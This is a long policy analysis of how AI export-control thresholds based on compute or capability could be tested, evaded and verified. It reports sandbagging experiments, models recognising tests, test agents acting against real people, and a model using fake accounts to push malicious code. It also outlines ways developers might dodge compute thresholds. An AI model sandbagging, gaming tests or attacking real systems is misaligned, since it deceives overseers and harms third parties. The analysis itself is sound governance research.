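All of this assumes one try per task. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of single, independent tries succeeds at least once in ten tries 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). Whether it exceeds a 50 percent threshold therefore depends on whether the tester counts single tries or the best of ten. Among the published tests that Epoch AI reviewed, Cybench scores come from one try, Anthropic's test on digital contracts allows eight, and OpenAI's cyber ranges allow 16. With a 20 percent chance of success on each try, the model would score 20, 83 and 97 percent on these tests, respectively.

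The formula fails if the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Ten tries per task then give the same 20 percent success rate as one. A tester has to record results task by task, because the average can't distinguish this case from one where the formula works.

The number of tries to allow depends on the attack. Someone writing an attack on a common program can test it repeatedly on their own copy without anyone noticing the failures. Someone inside a bank's network may get only one chance before an alarm goes off. An entry about writing attacks should probably count the best of several tries, and an entry about breaking into live networks should count single tries.

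The number of tokens matters just as much. AISI and the security company Irregular tested recent models with far larger token budgets than testers normally allow, and AISI reported the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million. It found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In the example, that is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would reach a legal threshold of 20 percent at around 14 million tokens.

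AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of a larger token budget by how long the tasks a model can do would take a human. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models went from doing tasks of about 2 hours with 80 percent reliability to doing tasks of about 14 hours. AISI concludes that capability varies with the budget, and that a score taken while capability is still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

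A tester could raise the budget until performance levels off, and AISI is trying to work out the "minimum informative budgets" this would take. On a health benchmark, every model it tested leveled off within the usual budget. But on multi-step attacks, performance may level off only at budgets no tester can afford. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found no plateau.

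A legal test could instead use cost to decide when to stop. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. If 50 runs cost $10 each and ten succeed, each success costs $50. An entry could cover any model that produces a working attack for less than, say, $1,000. That threshold gives the tester a reason to stop, and the figure is meaningful to someone judging the threat. Like any budget in dollars, it changes with token prices.

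The entry has to fix the tools too. AISI gave its models one that condensed their earlier work so that they could carry on past the limit of their memory, and it could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from the models. A company that tested without such a tool could get a much lower score in perfectly good faith. (It could also get one on purpose, which is a problem of evasion.)

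### With the safeguards off, and with them on

Testers switch off a model's refusals and filters to learn what its weights can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the institute disables some safety filters for this reason. Testers separately measure what a customer can get from the finished product by leaving all the safeguards on and trying to trick it into helping, so the result depends on their effort and skill.

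How well a filter prevents misuse depends on how many harmful requests must get through and whether the user can retry, as well as on the share it blocks. If a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests, a user who sends 100 rewordings of one request has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. If an attack needs 30 separate requests to succeed and a weaker filter blocks only 10 percent, all 30 get through 4 percent of the time, unless the user can retry the blocked ones.

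Models don't reliably provide this protection by themselves. Scale evaluated about 30 of them on DualChem. Even when a model recognized that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered.

Results with safeguards on also go out of date faster, because somebody may publish a new way around the safeguards, or the developer may change a filter without touching the weights. A test of the bare weights could reasonably stand for six months, but a test of the filters might be wrong within a week.

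### What testers found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Its evaluation is probably the best example of what careful testing can measure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI ran each task about five times with up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

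Three successes in ten runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 60 percent for the success rate. If the licensing threshold had been a 50 percent chance of taking over this network, AISI could not have said whether the model had crossed it. AISI also counted the steps completed in each run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32, and the next best model averaged 16. Counting steps gets more information from each expensive run, but an attacker who completes 22 steps has not taken over the network.

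In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That result alone is weak evidence of improvement, since two identical models with a 45 percent success rate would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed AISI's second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so the improvement was probably real. A test certificate therefore must identify the exact weights, because the name "Mythos Preview" covered versions with different abilities.

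Epoch AI found that poor comparisons had already confused the public debate. Some people had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview, but several of the comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others used tests on which both models had nearly reached the top score.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

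Epoch AI could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws, because models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark of that skill. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organizations, which exceeded the 2025 average by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

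This evidence could have supported a control on exploit development, but not one on finding flaws, because the number of flaws found depends on the budget and on how many earlier tools have already removed. A model's position relative to a trend also can't serve as a legal threshold, because being seven months ahead of the trend does not show that a model is dangerous.

AISI's latest range result is much less ambiguous. The range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If the runs were independent, a model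 with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 only about one time in 20, so the true rate on this network is very likely higher.

Even so, a company's lawyers would find grounds to challenge the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. In a licensing case, the company would demand a new test, and the procedure should grant one. The procedure would also need to define "completed run", because a tester allowed to discard runs that end early could unintentionally discard the failures.

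### From test scores to harm

The Last Ones range has no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But testing a model alone may understate what it can do with a skilled person. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend heavily on how well people direct the models and check their work.

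Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured the gap directly in biology, where a person has to do the physical work, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants got goals but no instructions. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that model virus production: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and making a harmless virus.

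Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded (6.6 percent), as did four of the 77 with it (5.2 percent), a difference well within chance. People with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells, 69 percent against 55, and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

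The same models had done well on written biology tests. Several things may explain the difference. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner can't recognize as wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching somebody do it. And 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so they may not have got all the help the models could give.

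The result does not prove that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

Suppose a regulation had required a license for any model that doubles a novice's chance of success. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect and a doubling, so the largest trial of its kind would not have shown whether the models needed a license. They would have been exempt if the government had to prove that they met the threshold, and would have needed a license if the companies had to prove that they didn't. A trial needs roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.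 Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when several of the models they had tested were already old.

### New tools, delays and cost

A model can become more capable after its weights are exported, because someone writes better software around it or because cheaper tokens let users run it for longer. In AISI's tests, one recent model could reliably do tasks of about 40 minutes on a small token budget and about 4 hours on a large one, with no change to its weights. Hong and colleagues similarly note that specialized biology tools that appeared after their trial make fewer errors with DNA sequences.

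An expiry date doesn't help with copies that are already abroad, so a drafter can build a margin into the threshold instead. If each doubling of the budget adds five points to the success rate, and the budgets available to attackers are likely to quadruple within a couple of years, a government that worries about a 50 percent success rate should set the threshold at 40 percent. It would then require licenses for more models that are harmless today.

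Running the tests is cheap. At 50 million tokens, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Forty tasks with ten runs each would cost around $4,000, and 400 tasks would cost $40,000. The expensive parts are the experts who write new tasks and the secure computers. The tests also become outdated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months". A saturated test can still confirm that a model exceeds an old threshold, but it can't support a higher one.

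A preliminary evaluation can be quick. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, within days of that model's release. But an incident can interrupt testing. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that AI agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organizations. AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

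A two-month pause is a nuisance for researchers, but it would be a crisis for a licensing system because every company with a borderline model would be waiting. De Mooy's proposal that a missed deadline should count in the developer's favor works well against a slow agency. During a shutdown like AISI's, however, it would allow the release of weights for models that nobody had been able to test. It would be safer to send the decision to a second laboratory when the first misses its deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside assessors names several candidates, including MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which don't depend on money from AI developers.

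## Evasion of each kind of threshold and what an inspector can check

Careful testing helps only if the company wants an accurate result. A company that needs a license above a certain threshold has a reason to stay below it, or at least to appear to. The best-documented case of this so far involves chips.

### The chips that Nvidia redesigned for China

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Chinese distributors were soon advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800, which Clarke described in *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* as essentially an A100 with a slower link to other chips. The H800 was a similar version of the newer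 H100. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that the companies making such versions left peak processing performance unchanged.

Nvidia broke no law. But BIS came to believe that these chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had restricted, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In October 2023 it dropped the interconnect limit and wrote new ones. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-center chip needs an ordinary license for China if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92, where

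performance density = total processing performance / area of the chip's advanced circuits in square millimeters.

BIS added a density threshold "to prevent technical workarounds", mainly buying many weaker chips instead of a few strong ones. For example, suppose two data-center chips each score 1,700. A modern one with an area of 280 square millimeters has a density of 6.1 and needs a license, while an older, less efficient one with an area of 800 square millimeters has a density of 2.1 and doesn't. A plain cutoff of 1,600 would have covered both, along with gaming chips that BIS did not want to control. BIS also created a band of less powerful chips whose sellers only have to notify the government before shipping them to China (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

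Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) points out that BIS recognized the flaws in its limits and revised them within a year. That is quick for a regulator, but Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s in the meantime, and the US government can't take those chips back. The new rule was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls on five of its chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a total processing performance of 2,368, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. The government restricted the H20 by letter in 2025.

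Export Compliance Daily reported that an administration official called the 2023 limits a "bright line restriction". Exporters like bright lines because they can tell whether a product is restricted, but this also lets them design products that fall just below the limit. Drafters who publish a number can't prevent this, but they can choose a parameter that buyers would find hard to give up, unlike interconnect speed, whose reduction hardly mattered to Chinese buyers.

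For AI models, compute thresholds discourage evasion better than capability tests do. A developer who trains less to stay under a compute threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, unless that model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. A developer whose model deliberately fails a government test may give up nothing, because customers don't choose models by their scores on that test.

### Staying under a compute threshold

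The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to stop training early. Under the DeepMind scaling law, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations has a loss only about 0.001 higher than one trained with 10^26, a difference no customer would notice. Stopping early is legal, but it leaves a pattern, because several developers will declare totals just under the threshold. BIS could see this pattern if developers had to report every model above, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, much as the notification band lets it do for chips. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, would also require licenses for training runs near the threshold, so that a company couldn't train half of a model on one cloud order and half on another.

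Developers can also argue about what counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned training runs and the training of any teacher model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out abandoned runs and repeated calculations. The choice can decide whether a model needs a license, as in this invented example:

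| Activity | Operations | Final model only | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Training run abandoned halfway | 1.5 × 10^25 | Left out | Counts |
| Training text written by the developer's other models | 0.6 × 10^25 | Left out | Counts |
| Tests for national security risks | 0.2 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out |
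| Total | | 8.2 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

The broad count is harder to game because a company can't lower its total by moving work into another category. But the abandoned run didn't make the final model more dangerous, so including it makes compute a slightly worse proxy for risk. That hardly matters for a reporting duty, but a worldwide license requirement would cover a developer that wastes compute on failed runs and exempt a more skilled one with an equally good model.

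Casper and colleagues leave safety testing out of the compute count so as not to discourage it, but the developer would have to justify each exemption and estimate in an itemized report that an auditor can check. They also exempt free, open models from other developers, but suggest counting a model that the same developer published recently, for instance in the previous six months. Entry 4E091 seems to have lacked this safeguard. A company could have published a base model trained with 10^26 operations, added 2.4 × 10^25 in private, and kept the finished model outside the entry. But publishing the base model would have made it available to all the company's competitors, which makes this form of evasion much less attractive.

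They also suggest a separate threshold for cost. Machine-written text takes a lot of computation but little money, while text written by people is expensive but takes no computation, so a developer who switches between them to stay under one threshold moves closer to the other. But cost figures need the same care. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on its V3 model, but Casper and colleagues point out that this left out the cost of developing R1, a stronger model that V3 had learned from.

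A developer can also divide the work. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, which would cover two firms that each train half of a model under a contract. Dividing a run among several cloud companies is harder to detect. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares it to "structuring" in finance, where a money launderer splits a large sum into payments too small to report. A cloud company can spot a run spread over its own data centers fairly easily, but it can't see what the customer rents from other providers. Splitting a run this way is difficult for the customer, though, because few providers have enough chips for even a tenth of it.

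In the extreme version, a developer spreads a run over thousands of sites, each too small for a regulator to notice. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware would cost $31 million for 10^25 operations and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The larger run would need about 4,700 sites. Because each site has little memory, the model would have to be too small for that much compute, and it would only be as good as one trained normally with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. These figures are uncertain, since the largest published run of this kind used about 200 times less compute. But a company can avoid a 10^26 threshold at no extra cost by stopping at 9.5 × 10^25. Hiding makes more sense where the threshold is low or a government has forbidden the training. Rahman recommends countering it with a registry of chips, whistleblower programs and inspections,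 and expects little from monitoring internet traffic.

Finally, a developer can lie about the total. *Certified Safe* considers this perhaps the least worrying kind of evasion, because few data centers can train the largest models and a regulator can audit them at random. But this argument relied partly on a duty to report large data centers under the 2023 executive order, which lapsed in January 2025.

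### What the records can prove

Suppose a developer declares 7 × 10^25 operations and an inspector suspects 10^26. If the developer used Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent of their top speed, and each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, the two totals would leave these records:

| Record | 7 × 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 49 million | 69 million | Data-center operator |
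| Cloud bill at $1.80 an hour | $88 million | $125 million | Cloud company |
| Electricity | 68 gigawatt-hours | 97 gigawatt-hours | Power company |

The main advantage of compute thresholds is that people outside the developer often hold the evidence needed to check them. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data, whereas checking capabilities may require access to sensitive details. This advantage shrinks when the developer owns its data center, because the power company may then be the only independent source of evidence.

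These records can't settle a close case. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed instead of 40, then 69 million chip-hours come to only 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and the company is under the threshold. The inspector also needs the training log, which gives the number of weights and tokens at each step, and the copies of the model the developer saved during training. A dishonest developer could alter the log, but the inspector can pick one saved copy at random, repeat a short stretch of the training from there, and see whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes partial re-running of this kind among its methods.

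Showing that no other run took place is harder. Training a model and answering customers' questions both consist of basic arithmetic, so they look much alike on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests accounting for so much of the chips' time that too little remains for a forbidden run. A data center with 30,000 H100s has about 263 million chip-hours a year. To rule out a hidden run of 69 million chip-hours, its owner would have to account for at least 74 percent of that total.

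Sensors may eventually help inspectors detect training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that recognizes training from the electric current a chip draws. The monitor compares this current with a sample that the operator records of its declared work. If the operator records the sample dishonestly, the monitor can miss training without giving any warning, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording.

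Even a cooperative company may not know what its records contain. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases where its Claude models had broken into real systems, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling files for METR, the company found a set of transcripts the search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident. A licensing rule should therefore specify which logs a developer must keep and let the inspector choose the samples.

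### Scoring low on a capability test

A developer can get a low score without cheating by choosing a small token budget, basic tools and few attempts. An inspector can't easily tell whether it made those choices to save money or to hide what the model can do. A published test procedure removes most of these choices. Sales material is also useful evidence. If a company advertises a model as an expert at exploiting software flaws but tells BIS that it completed 3 of 40 tasks, the company should have to explain the discrepancy.

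"Sandbagging" means deliberately hiding an ability during a test. A developer could train a model to do badly on certain tasks, or remove a skill so superficially that a little further training brings it back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined how well testers can detect this. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model with 70 billion weights and trained two of them to hide abilities. A second team had to find those two. It classified only one of the five correctly, and wrongly flagged all of the other three. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

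Further training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in both models with hidden abilities. It sometimes improved the models without them too, so the second team still had trouble telling the two kinds apart.

For a license, recovering a hidden ability matters more than detecting the deception. BIS needs to know what someone with the weights could get the model to do, including by training it further. A capability entry could therefore use the model's best score after a small, fixed amount of extra training by the tester. If a model that was not sandbagging improves after one example, that is a false alarm in a test for sandbagging, but the higher score is still the right one for classifying the weights. The amount of training has to stay small, or the test will measure the tester's training data instead of the developer's model.

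It is unclear how far this result carries over to a government hacking test. The models in the experiment all came from one family, hid their abilities in a fairly simple way, and were tested on questions with definite answers. A model that reasons about when to hold back might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal this, but it might also resist the extra training.

To penalize a company for sandbagging, BIS would need evidence of the act itself. Psychologists detect faked memory loss by asking multiple-choice questions. A person who scores far below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing would get ten or fewer right about once in 7,000 tries. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models instructed to do badly. The models tended to favor certain answer positions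 instead of avoiding the right answers, so the method is unlikely to catch them.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, even if nobody trained it to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believes.

Experts can disagree about whether this has happened. After Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people in a test by AISI, the institute and Anthropic investigated, compared it with other models, and agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Although this dispute was about conduct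 rather than hacking skill, a licensing official would face the same question about a surprisingly low score, and would have to answer it with the company's lawyers involved.

Legally, a company that honestly reports a low score hasn't made a false statement, even if the model underperformed on the test (sandbagging), but it could still owe a civil penalty for exporting without a license. The fairest solution is to base the license requirement on the model's measured ability and any penalty on what the company knew. A safe harbor for companies that follow the test procedure should cover only those that also disclose any signs of sandbagging they have seen.

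METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before it released GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. BIS could turn such a checklist into a signed declaration. The company might have to state whether it had trained the model on similar tests, whether it had tried to remove any skill, and whether the model's reasoning ever included references to being tested.

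### Government testers, retests and penalties

The most direct remedy for weak testing is for the government to run the test itself on a version without safeguards. Developers have agreed to this before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off when AISI tested Mythos 5.

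The inspector also has to know that the company exported the same weights it submitted. An inspector can check this easily with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the code, so the inspector can compare the hash of the copy in a foreign data center with the hash of the copy that CAISI tested. A hash doesn't help when customers use a model over the internet, because they never receive the file. In that case, CAISI could buy an ordinary account and repeat some of its tests without telling the developer.

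Penalties for false statements deter lying only if they are large enough. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets penalties of up to $1 million, according to Rahman. That wouldn't deter a company with a $200 million contract, but the EAR's maximum civil penalty of $400 million might. If the company expects to make $100 million on the contract, it should expect to lose money by lying once the chance of being caught and fined the maximum exceeds 25 percent.

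A developer that lies about compute is probably more likely to be caught than one that rigs a capability test, because cloud and power companies have their own records. Evidence of a rigged test mostly stays with the developer, in its code, messages and employees' memories. Whistleblower protection is therefore especially valuable under a capability threshold.

### How far METR depended on Anthropic

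In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). That claim is broader than whether a model passes a hacking test, but the review is a good example of what an outsider can check. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

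METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But its evidence about those capabilities came from Anthropic. Evidence supplied by the company may be good enough for a second opinion when the company is trying to be accurate, but it would be close to useless for deciding whether a company had understated a model's capabilities to avoid a license. METR also wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

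Reviewers with more access have been more critical. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had shared non-public material and answered more than two dozen questions for that review. In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

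Giving a reviewer access to evidence doesn't let anyone else check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That is a reasonable worry, but a company that loses a licensing case because of such evidence would want to see it, and so would its rivals.

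According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic had already announced a closer arrangement on October 15. It said it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over their published risk analysis. This arrangement comes close to what an inspector would need, but it is voluntary. BIS has the legal power to demand records and inspect premises in the United States, but it is less clear that it could run its own tests on a company's weights without the company's consent.

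### Developers outside the United States

BIS can claim authority over a model it cannot inspect. The 2025 rule covered some models trained abroad on American chips, but BIS cannot search an office in Paris, and a French company could refuse to hand over its weights for testing.

If the company sells access to the model, CAISI can open an account and test the finished product. A high score would show that the model exceeds the threshold, but a low score would prove very little, because the active safeguards could lower it and the developer could recognize the tests and interfere with them. If the company uses the model only internally, CAISI can't test it this way.

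Outsiders can estimate compute somewhat more easily, using chip sales, satellite images and power use. Epoch AI has estimated that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though OpenAI has disclosed neither figure. Such estimates are too rough to decide a close case, but they can show which developers are worth investigating. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists better methods as a research goal, so that developers and chip owners in countries that have little trust in each other could prove how they had used their chips without revealing secrets.

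BIS already has to rely on foreign companies in its chip controls. According to CSET, factories that make chips to other companies' designs can't check those designs against the performance limits, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. In 2023 BIS gave them a simpler warning sign: if a design has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory, the factory must investigate further. The 2025 rule's red flag for cloud companies used the same idea.

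BIS also has a precedent for handling refusals. Since October 2022, if a foreign government prevents BIS from checking on a buyer of American goods for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the buyer to its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. BIS could similarly presume that an AI model exceeds the threshold if its developer refuses a test. This would put pressure on a company that needs American chips, but almost none on a Chinese developer that has learned to do without them. It would also penalize a friendly company that refuses in order to protect its trade secrets.

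### Before training, before export and after release

Which measure is easier to check depends on when the inspector arrives:

| Stage | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Budgets, chip orders and cloud contracts give a usable estimate | There is no model to test |
| Before export | Bills and logs can confirm the total | Government testers can measure it if they get the weights |
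| After the developer publishes the weights | The file shows the number of weights but not the amount of training | Anyone with enough chips can test the model |
| After the developer sells remote access | The records stay with the developer and its suppliers | Outsiders can test only the product with its safeguards |

Before training, only a compute threshold can be checked, because there is no model to test. After training but before export, compute is still easier to check, because an inspector can compare records from several companies, whereas a capability test depends on one company's cooperation. But an inspector who gets the model's weights can learn much more by testing the model than by reading records such as electricity bills.

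Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its capabilities become easier to check than its training compute. Nobody can reliably tell from the file whether a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 25 trillion, which takes 6 × 10^25. But anyone can test what the model does. By then it is too late to stop the weights from spreading, but the test can still expose a false declaration. If a developer certified that its model completed 5 of 40 tasks, and CAISI downloads the same weights and finds that they complete 20, the developer either tested badly or lied.

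## Whether to control weights, remote access or publication

A test can establish that a model writes working attacks on up-to-date software, but it doesn't settle what the government should restrict. The developer might send a copy of the weights to a data center in India, let customers in India use the model over the internet, or post the weights for anyone to download. Export law treats these three actions very differently:

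| What the developer does | What people abroad get | Can the developer undo it? | Usual position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the weights | The model itself | No | An export, but no list entry covers it |
| Sells remote access | The model's answers, usually with safeguards on | It can close the account | Probably a service, not an export |
| Publishes the weights | The model itself, for everyone | No | Outside the EAR |

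### Transferring the weights

Sending weights abroad fits the ordinary idea of an export, because an identifiable file leaves one place and arrives in another. Letting a foreign engineer work directly with the weights inside the United States is probably a release of technology too, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Weights are also easier to guard than most software, because the files are so large that an operator can limit and monitor the few routes by which they could leave. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The 2025 rule required operators to take special care with any interface through which someone could extract the weights within six months. For a one-terabyte file, that covers any interface faster than about 64 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home connection.

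### Using a model on a US server

BIS issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing between 2009 and 2014, before anyone sold access to a large language model. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. If a foreign customer creates something on the rented computers and takes it home, the provider is not the exporter. The provider also does not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

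Under the opinion, a provider that sends the customer non-public software or manuals may still be exporting them. An American company also still needs a license for a service it knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that, under the 2011 opinion, a provider does not need deemed-export licenses for its own foreign IT workers who can access customers' controlled data on its network, again because the provider is not the exporter.

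The third opinion is closest to the case of AI. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS considered customers who use all of a program's functions on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign customer sends data to the server and gets processed data back. As a result, a foreign government agency could use some restricted encryption programs on the US server without the license it would have needed to download them.

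DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing soon afterward, thought the three opinions together explained how cloud companies could serve foreign customers without export authorization. AI companies would have reason to read them the same way, because a customer sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights.

The opinions leave some room for the opposite view. They depend on the facts each company described, and BIS added in 2014 that "there may be export of technology" when someone uses software in the cloud. Ordinary cloud software mostly processes what the customer supplies, but an AI model can provide information the customer never had. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. Harvard Law Review replies that this theory concerns particular answers, and that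 BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release of it.

BIS could also argue that access amounts to a release because customers can distill the model by training their own on its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, which the EAR leaves out of deemed exports even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good legally, but distillation may be much cheaper than reconstructing source code. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples, at an assumed 5,000 tokens each, come to 4 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a customer could buy that much text for $40,000, or $40 on each of a thousand accounts. The customer's model would not acquire every skill of the original, and a provider can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning. Still, a regulator that allows unlimited access can't assume that the model's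 abilities will stay on the provider's server.

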